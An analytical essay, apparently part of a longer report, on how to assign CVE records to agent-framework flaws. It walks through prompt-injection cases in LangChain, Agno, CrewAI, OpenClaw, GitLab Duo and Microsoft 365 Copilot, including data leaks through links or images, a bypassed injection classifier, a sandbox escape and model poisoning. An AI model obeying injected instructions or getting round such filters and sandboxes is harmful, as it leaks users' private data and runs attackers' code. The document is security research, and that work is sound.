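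The substitution test can also give misleading results. A tool meant to run shell commands would be unsafe behind a public web form even if it works as documented, so the test helps only when the function was supposed to be safe with that kind of input. A product can also pass the test and still have a flaw. In the case of the leaked salary spreadsheet, a web request from the logged-in user to email the file would have been legitimate. The problem was that somebody else had supplied the instruction, and the test misses this if the imagined request comes from the user.

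### From evaluated sums to saved data in LangChain

LangChain had a similar problem in 2023. Its `LLMMathChain` component answered arithmetic questions by asking a model to write Python and then running the result, so someone who could influence the question could get other code to run (CVE-2023-29374). Because the component needed only arithmetic, the project replaced the general Python call with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. This reduced the danger, but numexpr's evaluation function also turned out to allow code execution, which led to CVE-2023-39631.

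Another component, `PALChain`, had a model write a short program to solve a word problem. After CVE-2023-36258, LangChain added checks on the generated code and moved `PALChain` to a separate package for experimental features. CVE-2023-44467 then recorded a way around the checks, using an operation they did not prohibit. Microsoft's researchers later exploited the same kind of omission in Semantic Kernel. `PALChain` is a less clear example of misplaced trust than `LLMMathChain` because its purpose was to run model-written programs.

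A later LangChain flaw, CVE-2025-68664, shows that trusting model output can be dangerous even without a tool call. It concerns serialisation, which turns an object in memory into data that can be stored or sent. Loading the data rebuilds the object. LangChain marks its own objects with the key `lc` so that it can recognise them when loading them.

Ordinary data can contain the same key, so LangChain should have escaped it when saving, to mark it as data. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the project's advisory, explains that two saving functions failed to do this. An attacker who could put the key into data could therefore make LangChain treat that data as one of its own objects. Applications were at risk even if they loaded only data they had saved themselves.

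The false object could name a secret, such as an API key, and LangChain would fetch it from the program's environment variables, the settings the program receives from the operating system. The attacker would still need a way to get the secret out of the application. The false object could also make LangChain create other objects with settings the attacker chose, though an existing check allowed only objects from classes in LangChain's own packages. Creating some of these objects might open network connections or access files.

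According to the advisory, the most common attack route is a model's reply. Besides text, a reply has fields for extra information, and an attacker can control some of them through prompt injection. Some of LangChain's streaming functions, which pass on a reply as it arrives, save and reload those fields. A chatbot with no tools could therefore be exposed if its developer used one of these functions.

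The flaw passes the substitution test easily. The advisory lists twelve ways an application could be exposed, and several need no model reply, such as loading untrusted documents into a store or fetching an untrusted configuration from LangChain's online hub. Its demonstration doesn't use a model either. It builds a small set of data by hand, saves it and reloads it, and the reloaded copy contains a secret from the environment.

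LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package by escaping the special key. By default, the package's loading functions now rebuild only objects on a permitted list, don't fetch secrets from the environment, and block a type of template that can run code. Developers can change these settings, and the advisory warns that the new defaults may break some applications.

The advisory calls the stricter defaults "security hardening" and only the missing escape a "bug", which leaves open whether the old default was itself a vulnerability under rule 4.1.3.6. The missing escape let false objects in when an application reloaded its own data, and the old default made secrets available to them. It is reasonable to call the missing escape the main defect, but the old default made it much more harmful.

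### Could anyone have reached the flaws without prompt injection?

Microsoft's researchers blame both Semantic Kernel flaws on agent architecture and tool design, not on the model, and compare them with early web applications that passed visitors' input directly to databases and file systems. The comparison fits because the code that acts on the model's output can keep instructions and data separate. It can compare a city name as a value without running it as code, and it can check a file path before writing anything. David C's warning against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection applies to the prompt, where instructions and data can't be fully separated.

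Microsoft goes too far when it says that the model behaved "exactly as designed". The model is meant to turn requests into tool calls, but developers also train models to give priority to legitimate instructions, so a model that obeys a hostile hotel review has not done everything its developer intended. More accurately, the framework's authors should have expected the model to do this sometimes.

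The March entry describes an attack on the search filter that involves no model, and the LangChain advisory also includes routes that don't need one. A supplier could still object to Microsoft's view by arguing that prompt injection is the real cause and that the code was harmless until the model misbehaved, since Microsoft's researchers list a way to inject a prompt as one of the conditions for CVE-2026-26030. For the search filter, that argument is wrong because the attack in the March entry works without a model.

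The objection is stronger for the download helper, because the mistaken label exposed it specifically to the model. Even so, an attacker may not have to trick the model into disobeying anyone. If an agent on a company's server is open to the public, an attacker could ask it to save a file in a particular folder. A model that ignored every instruction in web pages and documents might still do so, because the request came from its user.

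It is also normal for a flaw to be reachable only through other software. An attacker can reach the photo library's flaw only through an application that accepts photos from strangers, yet people still regard the missing path check as the library's flaw. The repairs also support treating the flaw as the framework's. After the upgrade, the model may still write the malicious city name, but the filter should reject it, and the model can no longer call the download helper. Training the model to refuse one malicious prompt would leave the old code in place, where a differently worded prompt or an application without a model could still reach it.

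The objection does show that the practical danger depends partly on the model. Microsoft demonstrated the search-filter attack with a locally run model and an agent its own researchers had built. It reported no success rate and did not compare models, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. Even after an upgrade, a hostile review could still make a hotel assistant search the wrong city or save a misleading itinerary in a permitted folder.

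## Tools that are meant to run whatever the model asks

Unlike Semantic Kernel's search filter, which ran code by accident, some tools are advertised as a way to run code. A developer who wants an agent to analyse spreadsheets or repair software may give it a tool that runs any Python code or shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) the model writes. Such a tool isn't clearly missing a check on its argument, because the argument is supposed to be a program. The substitution test doesn't help here either.

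### The Agno record

Agno is an open-source Python framework for building agents. Its `PythonTools` and `ShellTools` let a model run Python and shell commands on the agent's own machine. According to CVE-2026-37003, published on 27 August 2026, Agno up to and including version 2.5.8 executes model-written arguments without sanitising them. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a web page or document and run code on the server of any agent that read it.

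OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), a copy of the record with its history, lists MITRE as the assigner. MITRE acts as a CNA of last resort, and the CVE Program, to save effort, lets such CNAs skip notifying suppliers that aren't CNAs. MITRE may therefore have published the record without asking Agno. It reserved the identifier on 6 April and published the record two days after the current rules took effect, so it isn't clear which version of the rules governed its decision.

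Agno does not appear to have replied publicly. OpenCVE shows no supplier advisory, workaround or sign of a dispute. HOL, which makes security software for AI agents, found no fixed version. Agno's silence doesn't mean it accepts the record, and its documentation suggests how it might answer. Agno's *Shell* warns that `ShellTools` runs any command the model constructs, "with no allowlist or confirmation gate". It advises developers to have a human supervise "untrusted prompts" and to run untrusted code in a sandbox. Agno's *Python* has a similar warning.

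The record's version range probably ends at 2.5.8 because that was the last version somebody tested. Agno had reached version 2.9.0 by August, and the warning still described a tool that runs anything. A scanner that relied on that range could stop raising alerts after 2.5.8 even though upgrading had changed nothing.

It is also hard to say what a fix would be. OpenCVE's automatically generated advice includes sanitising the arguments, but a filter can't reliably recognise harmful code when almost any code is allowed. The same command might delete a user's temporary files or an attacker's chosen target. LangChain's developers had this problem with their own Python tool. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes how one proposed fix stopped some of the reported attacks but still let attackers run system commands. The developers then discussed a restricted form of Python, a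 stripped-down container and WebAssembly as ways to limit what the code can do once it runs.

A realistic fix for Agno would probably be an approval step, a list of permitted commands or a sandbox, switched on by default. Any such restriction would break some applications that rely on an unrestricted shell. Another framework, AG2, already has some of these controls. AG2's *Local shell* tells developers to set allowed commands, blocked commands or read-only access before exposing its shell tool to untrusted prompts.

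### A folder limit in the same Python tool

Agno responded very differently to another report about `PythonTools`. The tool has a `base_dir` setting for the folder where it keeps its files, but it didn't check that file names stayed inside that folder, so a model could read, write or run files elsewhere. A researcher reported this to Agno in January 2026 (Raza, *Agno's PythonTools*, 2026). Agno thanked him the next day and, according to HOL's *CVE-2026-76832* (2026), released a fix that same day. Since version 2.3.24, the tool has worked out the full path and refused files outside the folder unless a developer turns the check off.

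The record for this flaw, reproduced in OSV's *Agno PythonTools Path Traversal via joinpath file_name argument* (2026), describes an escape from "the intended base_dir boundary". CVE-2026-37003 mentions no such boundary. But as HOL points out, the path check isn't a sandbox. `PythonTools` can still run any Python the model writes, including code that opens any file the agent's process can open. The check mainly protects deployers who let the model read files but have removed the functions that run code. For other deployers, the fix corrects a real mistake but doesn't make the agent much safer.

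`ShellTools` also has a `base_dir` setting, but it only sets the folder where a command starts. Agno explains this clearly in its warning, but a developer who knew the setting only from `PythonTools` could easily expect it to do more.

### The case for refusing a record

A supplier can argue that a tool like `ShellTools` does what its documentation describes, and that the deployer chose to enable it and controls isolation and approval. By this reasoning, the attack crossed no boundary that the supplier promised to defend.

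Agno's current warnings support the claim about documentation, although it isn't clear when Agno added them. An example in Agno's older documentation turns on the shell tool in one line, and the steps for running it don't mention a sandbox. In *Security best practices, especially preventing prompt injection*, a post on Agno's forum, a developer adopting the framework asked about built-in protections and couldn't find anything in the documentation. Agno's *Python tools* includes an example agent called "Safe Mode" that can't install packages but still runs Python. A CNA looking for an implicit security policy could reasonably take that name into account, although an example's name is a weak promise.

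The deployer's choice is a stronger point in Agno's favour, because an agent has no shell until a developer adds one. But a developer who adds a shell may not have chosen to let it run without supervision, since that is the tool's default. Some frameworks also have a default for where commands run. Strands Agents runs its command and file tools directly on the host machine if the developer leaves out the `sandbox` parameter. Its documentation warns that "The default is not a sandbox" and recommends it only for trusted local development.

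Deployers are also well placed to isolate an agent, since they know where it runs and what data it needs. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists sandboxing, minimal permissions and monitoring among the practices available to them. The forum is an industry body for leading AI companies, which have an interest in deployers taking on this work. A deployer can't turn on a safe mode that doesn't exist, but Agno's warnings do recommend containers, virtual machines and a sandbox service called Daytona.

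E2B, another sandbox provider, has a toolkit for Agno that runs Python away from the agent's machine, but the full toolkit also includes functions that copy files between the sandbox and any path on that machine. E2B warns developers not to give these functions to an untrusted agent without restricting the paths. A deployer who tried to follow Agno's advice but ignored that warning would recreate the danger of Semantic Kernel's download helper.

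The claim that no boundary was crossed is the hardest to defend, because agents routinely read untrusted content. Agno advises supervision for "untrusted prompts", which a developer might take to mean messages from unknown users. In CVE-2026-37003, the instructions come from a web page or document that a trusted user may have asked the agent to read. Whoever wrote that content has no permission to run commands on the server, and few deployers would think they had granted it by adding a shell tool. A supplier can reply that it warned deployers the shell had no protection, so they had no reason to expect any.

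On balance, the argument that the tool is meant to run whatever the model asks is convincing against the claim that its code is defective, but less so against the complaint that it starts without approval or isolation by default. CVE-2026-37003 would be easier to defend if it described that default instead of "unsanitized" arguments, because sanitising can't make arguments to a general-purpose shell safe.

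### One shell tool, four ways

Suppose a framework includes a tool called `run_command`, and a hidden instruction in a web page makes the model use it to copy the server's passwords. How a CNA should treat this depends largely on how the framework supplied the tool.

If every new agent has a shell tool and the documentation never mentions it, the CNA should record a vulnerability. Developers would be surprised to learn that their agent had a shell, and rule 4.1.3.2 covers surprising defaults.

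The decision on a CVE record is less certain when every agent has the tool but the supplier clearly warns about it, because the rules on defaults then support either outcome. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can control through messaging apps. Its *Security trust model* states that running commands on the host without approval is "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Refusing a record is fairly reasonable when the person who read the warning also owns the machine, but harder to justify when a company builds a service on the tool for customers who never saw the warning.

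A CNA should not record a vulnerability when a developer turns on a tool that is off by default, provided that the consequences are well documented or commonly understood. Agno seems to fit this rule because developers have to add `ShellTools` themselves, but once they add it, it runs commands without asking for approval. A CNA could judge either the framework's default, which leaves the tool off, or the tool's own default, which requires no approval. The record doesn't show which default MITRE judged. Agno's current warnings would support a refusal in either case, but more strongly if the CNA judges the framework's default.

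If the supplier advertises a sandbox and a command escapes from it, the CNA should record a vulnerability, whether the tool was on or off by default, because the boundary the supplier promised has failed. Something close to this happened with CrewAI's code interpreter, which was meant to run Python in a Docker container, separated from the rest of the machine. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) explains that if the tool couldn't reach Docker, it fell back to a weaker sandbox written in Python. This sandbox blocked a list of dangerous modules, but the list omitted `ctypes`, which lets Python call C functions. Code could use `ctypes` to escape the sandbox and run on the host.

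CrewAI replied that it had documented the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. This would have been a good defence if the fallback sandbox had contained the code. CrewAI acknowledged that leaving `ctypes` off the blocklist was an oversight and that users might expect Docker isolation throughout. Two of the resulting records, CVE-2026-2275 and CVE-2026-2287, concern the broken sandbox and the silent fallback. Developers had to enable code execution first, but this did not excuse the flaws, because they had enabled isolated execution and got weaker isolation than they had chosen.

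CrewAI at first planned to block `ctypes` and considered making the tool stop if Docker was unavailable. By 20 May it had removed the tool and was telling developers to use external sandboxes. The removal ended the false promise of isolation, but developers who still wanted the feature had to find and maintain a sandbox themselves.

### The policies of four frameworks

Some suppliers state in advance which failures they will treat as vulnerabilities. LangChain launched a reporting programme for its open-source projects on 30 July 2026. The programme accepts prompt injection only as a way to exploit a flaw in a framework's code. CrewAI excludes reports that a model "can be jailbroken" (persuaded to break its own safety rules) unless they show a defect specific to CrewAI. LangChain's *Security policy* also advises developers to assume that a model may use any access they give it.

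| Framework | Prompt injection | Trusted operators | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, open source | Counts only when it exploits a flaw in framework code | Running a developer's code, settings and integrations as designed is expected | Recommended to developers |
| Agno | Warns about "untrusted prompts" without defining them | No definition in the tool warnings, which ask for human supervision | None in the local tools; recommends a container, virtual machine or Daytona |
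| CrewAI | Excludes generic jailbreaks without a CrewAI defect | Not mentioned in the reporting policy | Not mentioned in the reporting policy; CrewAI now recommends external sandboxes |
| OpenClaw | Doesn't count without a policy, authentication or sandbox bypass | One operator, or a team whose members trust each other, per installation | Recommended for strong boundaries; by default, commands run on the host without approval |

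A report like CVE-2026-37003 would not qualify as a vulnerability under the LangChain and OpenClaw policies, because the tool ran a command as designed and the attacker didn't bypass any other control. CrewAI's policy is harder to apply because it doesn't specify whether a missing approval step is a CrewAI defect. Its policy from early 2026, as copied in CrewAI's listing on another site, didn't mention prompt injection.

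LangChain and OpenClaw have also made their exclusions more precise. A copy of LangChain's policy from October 2025 excluded whole directories of tools from bounties, and LangChain expected developers to understand the security implications. Under the new programme, eligibility depends on what caused the failure. LangChain's serialisation flaw would qualify even if an attacker exploited it through prompt injection, because the missing escape was in LangChain's code. An apparently older copy of OpenClaw's policy excluded "Prompt injection attacks" without exception, which could have ruled out reports of real flaws in OpenClaw's own controls.

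### When a written policy settles the case

OpenClaw illustrates why the exception for bypasses matters. It gives its agent a tool for changing some of the assistant's settings, with a guard that protects the sensitive ones. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a hand-maintained list of forbidden settings, which fell behind as the developers added settings to OpenClaw. A manipulated model could then change how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes could survive a restart.

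OpenClaw rated the flaw as high severity even though an attacker might reach it through prompt injection. Its security model treats the language model as untrusted, and OpenClaw had set up the guard as an explicit boundary between the model and the operator. It could therefore call the flaw a vulnerability without debating whether the model should have obeyed the injected instructions. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

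The boundary may protect less than it seems to. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without requiring approval, so a manipulated model could presumably edit the settings file through the shell instead of the guarded tool. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change that file as a trusted operator. Like Agno's path check, the guard is most useful to people who have already restricted what the agent can run.

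A policy is also more convincing when the supplier runs the system it covers. LangChain has a separate programme, hosted by Intigriti, for its own applications and infrastructure. There it accepts reports of agents escaping their sandbox or using their abilities to reach data beyond their intended limits, whereas in its open-source frameworks it leaves those boundaries to developers. The difference is defensible because LangChain can fix the isolation of its own servers but can't configure everyone else's.

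Other statements mostly move the risk to the deployer. Langflow, a tool for building agents in a visual editor, runs code by design. Langflow's *Security* says that it doesn't isolate users who share one Langflow process, and that its access controls are "designed for usability, not security enforcement". A company that gave two departments separate accounts might reasonably expect their data to stay separate. The statement warns against relying on the access controls for this, but it doesn't offer another boundary between users that Langflow would fix if it failed.

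A researcher can test such a policy by asking which failures between the two parties the supplier would accept as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw, for example, would accept an unauthorised change to a protected setting as a failure between the model and its operator. Langflow may not accept any failure between two users of the same process. Its policy still helps careful deployers, who can run separate copies, but a CNA should not treat it as proof that ordinary users expected no separation.

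It also matters when a warning was added. If Agno added its shell warning only after a researcher reported the behaviour, the warning isn't evidence of what earlier deployers agreed to. Those who enabled `ShellTools` from the older one-line example would have a better case for a CVE record than those who enabled it after reading the warning.

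## Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

Sometimes neither an agent's tools nor its settings are at fault. Suppose the office assistant's email tool sends only to addresses inside the company, and the administrator, having read the documentation, has turned off approval for internal email. A warehouse worker with no permission to see salaries hides an instruction in a shared memo about parking. When a manager asks for a summary of the memo, the model opens the salary spreadsheet and emails it to the warehouse worker. The file tool correctly confirmed that the manager may read the spreadsheet, and the email tool correctly confirmed that the address was internal.

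The code is not missing a check here, and under rule 4.1.3.5 the supplier is not to blame for a well-documented change that an administrator made. The spreadsheet reached the wrong person only because the model followed text in a document. A CVE record would have to treat that behavior, or the decision to build an assistant around a model that behaves this way, as the vulnerability.

### NVIDIA's case against records for models

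NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE record should almost never name the model. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that does nothing until other software loads it. NVIDIA sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some are flaws in the surrounding software. Others are supply chain problems, such as tampered weights. The rest are statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to adversarial input, which NVIDIA says aren't vulnerabilities because the model is doing what it was trained to do.

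In its view, CVE identifiers exist to track discrete weaknesses that somebody can fix. Machine learning in general is open to adversarial input, so a record for one model would only repeat that a known attack works on models, and wouldn't help anyone repair that model.

NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning an identifier. Has the model failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost all cases. Its examples are jailbreaks and doctored images, not instructions in a shared memo, but the argument also applies to the memo, because the model produced text from text and another company's model might have done the same.

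The exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned. An attacker who adds malicious samples to the training data can plant a backdoor, for example one that makes an image classifier mislabel any picture containing a hidden trigger. The poisoned model is a specific file with a reproducible fault, so users can identify the file and replace it. NVIDIA thinks such a file may deserve a CVE record, although it would often prefer to handle the problem by checking where models and data come from.

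### How the argument fares under the CVE rules

The weakest premise is that a vulnerability must be fixable, because under Rule 4.2.7 CNAs are to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. A flaw in a router, for example, can get a CVE record even if the router's maker has gone out of business.

NVIDIA also paraphrases the definition of a vulnerability too narrowly. It mentions a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but omits behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An assistant that lets whoever wrote a memo direct a manager's tools could fit the omitted part. A model on its own fits less easily, because the application sets that policy, and the model's developer usually doesn't know whose documents the model will read or who may see which files.

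Being common to all models doesn't by itself rule out a CVE record. Path traversal is common too, and thousands of products have their own records for it. But each of those records identifies a separate mistake in a particular program, such as the missing check in the photo library, and nobody can point to a similar mistake in a model that obeyed the parking memo. Rule 4.2.3 doesn't defeat this argument, because NVIDIA's objection would apply to any product with no specific defect to identify and isn't based simply on the technology being AI.

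Rule 4.1.6, on imperfect defences, helps NVIDIA as well, since training a model to give priority to legitimate instructions is one of them.

Readers could also do little in response to a record for a bare model. They could switch to another model or connect fewer tools, but that advice would be the same whichever model they used. The rules don't require a record to give readers something to act on, though, and according to rule 4.4.3, an identifier is valuable partly because it gives people a shared name for a problem they are still arguing about.

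NVIDIA's argument therefore depends mainly on prompt injection not being specific to one model, which might not always be true. Suppose a developer's update accidentally makes a model follow instructions in documents far more often than the previous version did, and the next update reverses this. The model has failed at something its developer trained it to do, and an identifier would tell users which version to avoid. NVIDIA makes an exception only for deliberate poisoning, but by its own questions this accidental fault seems to qualify too.

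### Private issues leaked from GitLab

NVIDIA's argument allows records that name applications, and suppliers have published some in which prompt injection is the stated flaw. One is CVE-2024-3303, which affects GitLab's Duo Chat, an assistant that answers questions about a user's code and tasks. joaxcar (2024) reported it through GitLab's bug bounty in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*. An attacker posted a comment containing instructions in a public project. When a victim asked Duo Chat about that page, the reply could include a harmless-looking link, and clicking it sent the contents of a private issue to the attacker's website. The attack worked about one time in three.

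The report separated two problems. Duo Chat treated other people's comments as part of its instructions, which joaxcar thought was probably hard to fix. It also created links to any outside website, which was easy to fix in ordinary code. GitLab could stop displaying links, allow only links to approved domains, or warn users before they left the site.

The official record, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), mentions only the first problem. GitLab assigned the identifier itself and labelled the weakness CWE-1427. The description doesn't mention links, and the only solution listed is to upgrade. In its release notes of 12 February 2025, eleven months after the report, GitLab (2025) called the flaw "mitigated" but didn't explain what it had changed.

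GitLab later made the Duo Chat window clean up links before displaying them, in a code change headed *fix: add frontend duo link sanitization*. One of the test prompts closely follows joaxcar's report, so the developers probably had that attack in mind. However, the change doesn't mention the CVE identifier, and GitLab (2025) released it on 7 April, almost two months after declaring the flaw mitigated, so it can't have been the February repair.

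On the day of the February release, the security company Legit Security reported another leak from Duo. The company's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes hiding instructions in source code, commit messages and comments, all of which influenced Duo's answers. Duo had the same access as its user, including to private code. It also displayed replies piece by piece as they arrived, which let an image tag through. The victim's browser then automatically requested the image from an address that contained private source code. Legit Security credits the April change with closing this route by blocking images and forms that pointed to outside domains.

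Accounts of GitLab's position differ. According to Legit Security, GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and fixed both it and the display flaw. Techzine reports that GitLab left other injection risks unfixed and told Legit Security that it didn't consider them a security issue because they didn't directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. Both accounts could be accurate if GitLab was distinguishing leaks of private code from merely misleading answers. That distinction is hard to defend in some cases, because Legit Security also got Duo to recommend a malicious software package and to describe a malicious code change as safe. A developer who trusted either answer could damage a project's integrity.

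### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sent an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Its answer included an image whose web address contained private information, and the employee's application sent out that information when it tried to load the image.

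Microsoft had anticipated much of this. A classifier checked for injected instructions but missed an email worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but recognised only those written in the usual way. The application also blocked images from unapproved domains, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses at anyone's request.

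Reddy and Gujral say that Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. They also report that Microsoft said customers didn't have to do anything and there was no evidence of attacks on real users. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing an actual data leak from a production system. That is doubtful, because joaxcar demonstrated a leak from GitLab's live service in March 2024, though that leak needed a click.

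It is less clear what Microsoft changed. The record, as copied in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes "AI command injection" in a service that only Microsoft hosts, and gives no version number or account of the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, and that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming content. Stripping them would not stop the model from writing a new link in its answer, so Microsoft probably made other changes too.

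Microsoft published this record even though its customers had nothing to install. That counts against NVIDIA's view that an identifier is worthwhile only if it helps users fix something.

Neither record is as pure a case as the parking memo, because in both products the private data left through a link or an image that ordinary code could have blocked. The records show that GitLab and Microsoft will call a prompt-injection leak in their own products a vulnerability, even if the model remains open to other injections. They don't establish that either supplier would publish a record if every such route were closed and the model still followed an outsider's instructions.

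### Three ingredients of a leak

A third view is that the flaw lies in how a system's features combine, rather than in the model or any single line of code. Writing about the GitLab Duo leak, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "nasty security hole" in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each element can be harmless alone. An assistant that reads strangers' web pages but has no private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only its owner's files is unlikely to encounter a stranger's instructions.

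GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, had an earlier flaw of the same kind. Willison explains in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub fixed it by blocking images from untrusted domains. The model could presumably still follow injected instructions, but it could no longer use an image to leak what it had read.

| Product | Where the attacker's text was | Data at risk | Way out | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
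| GitLab Duo Chat (CVE-2024-3303) | Comment in a public project | Private issues | A link the victim clicked | February repair not described; links cleaned up from April 2025 |
| GitLab Duo (Legit Security's report) | Hidden text in a public project | Private source code | An image that loaded automatically | Images and forms pointing to outside domains blocked |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) | Email from outside the company | Emails and files | An image loaded through Microsoft Teams | Server-side fix; reportedly limits on outside messages |
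| GitHub Copilot Chat | Code the assistant could see | Code the assistant could see | An image that loaded automatically | Images from untrusted domains blocked |

In each case where the fix is known, the supplier blocked the route by which data could leave. That route is often the easiest ingredient to remove, because users rarely need an assistant to load images from unfamiliar websites. Blocking it doesn't work for the parking memo, because the company wants the assistant to send internal email. The supplier would have to limit the data the assistant can access instead.

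David C recommends a rule for this from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading the warehouse worker's memo, the office assistant would have only that worker's access, so it couldn't open the salary spreadsheet. Ordinary code can enforce this however persuasive the memo is. But the rule would also prevent some legitimate work. A manager might want to compare salaries with figures from a report that a junior colleague wrote, and many documents have several authors with different permissions. Reddy and Gujral accept a similar drawback for Copilot, which may miss relevant information if it can't use outside email.

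The combination view explains leaks better than other kinds of harm. If the memo had told the model to delete the spreadsheet, the attacker would have needed only those instructions and a delete tool, not a way to send information out. For harm in general, the dangerous combination is an attacker's text and any power that the attacker shouldn't have.

The view is also very broad as a basis for CVE records. Most useful workplace assistants read other people's text, handle private data and can send information out. If that combination alone were a vulnerability, nearly all of them would need a record, and NVIDIA's complaint about restating a general problem would apply to products as well as models. The view is more useful for finding a specific fault, such as an unnecessary image loader or a missing access limit that the supplier could have enforced.

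### Where the SQL injection comparison holds

People on different sides of this argument compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C, who works at the NCSC, now considers the comparison dangerous but accepts part of it.

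Prompt injection and SQL injection begin in the same way: an application combines its own instructions with untrusted text, and some of that text acts as an instruction. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

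NVIDIA compares prompt injection to blind SQL injection to decide which product has the flaw. In blind SQL injection, an attacker works out what a database contains by sending it a long series of crafted queries. The database answers each query correctly, so the fault lies with the website that let a stranger's text into the queries. By the same reasoning, a model that follows instructions in a parking memo is like the database, and any CVE record should name the office assistant software that gave the model the memo.

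This is a sound argument about which product to name, but the comparison fails on the remedy. The website is clearly at fault because it didn't use parameterised queries, a known fix, and an assistant's developer has no equivalent fix for the prompt. NVIDIA suggests that the application should control access to the model and detect malicious queries. Controlling access does little about the memo, because the manager was entitled to use the assistant. Detection relies on a filter, and the one Microsoft had in front of Copilot was bypassed.

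David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix one by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they can't reliably tell who is asking.

He nevertheless describes prompt injection as a class of application vulnerability. In his account, the developer mixes instructions with untrusted content and then treats the model's reply as if a robust boundary separated them. The mistake is therefore the developer's misplaced trust, which the developer can correct even if the model's susceptibility is permanent. A better description of the flaw than "the model obeyed the memo" is that the office assistant treated a request to email the spreadsheet as the manager's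 own, when it could have come from anyone whose text the model had just read.

### Defences that work most of the time

If developers could train or filter the problem away, a model that still followed injected instructions would look more like a defective product. Microsoft's classifier is one of the better-documented filtering failures. Microsoft had deployed it in a widely used product, and Aim Security still got past it with careful wording. David C expects this of any defence that looks for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises developers to distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

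Another approach is to mark untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. David C cites Microsoft research that found marking makes injection harder. GitLab now puts code and logs inside tags for this reason. Its newer agent platform also tries to detect injection attempts and log or block them. GitLab acknowledges in its documentation that these guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

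GitLab's own record supports that caution. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* reports a later flaw in which hidden instructions in merge request comments made Duo's code review feature reveal confidential issues. GitLab had patched CVE-2024-3303 in release lines up to 17.8, but the same kind of attack worked through this different feature from 17.9 onwards. It isn't clear which guardrails were active, so the flaw doesn't show how well any particular one works.

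A defence that usually works can still fail against an attacker who can try many times, because the attacker needs only one success. If joaxcar's success rate of one in three applied independently to every attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. If better defences cut the rate to one in a hundred, an attacker who emailed a hundred employees would still have about a 63% chance of at least one leak. Real attempts aren't independent, and a supplier may notice the failures, which is one reason David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

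These cases come from people who set out to find flaws and published their successes. They show that the defences didn't remove the problem in GitLab or Copilot, but not how many attacks those defences stopped. Better training could make injection rare enough that many companies would accept the remaining risk. But before a supplier could depend on training to protect a salary spreadsheet, it would have to be far more reliable than any of the defences in these cases.

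A CNA that received a report about the parking memo could therefore reasonably refuse to issue a record naming the model. A record naming the office assistant is easier to defend, especially if the supplier had promised that the assistant would respect each employee's permissions. The warehouse worker used the assistant to get a file he had no permission to open, which would have broken that promise even though every permission check was correct. If the supplier had instead warned administrators that anyone who could share a document could direct the assistant's tools, the case for a record would be much weaker, and the administrator might have kept approval switched on.

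## One flaw or many, and whose product gets the record

A record for the office assistant would name one product from one supplier. Many agent flaws are harder to place because the same unsafe pattern appears in several layers of software. A protocol, a shared set of rules for how programs communicate, may include a risky step. The protocol's official software development kit (SDK) turns that step into code, frameworks build on the SDK, and thousands of applications build on the frameworks. A CNA has to decide how many vulnerabilities to count and which product each record should name.

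### What "independently fixable" means

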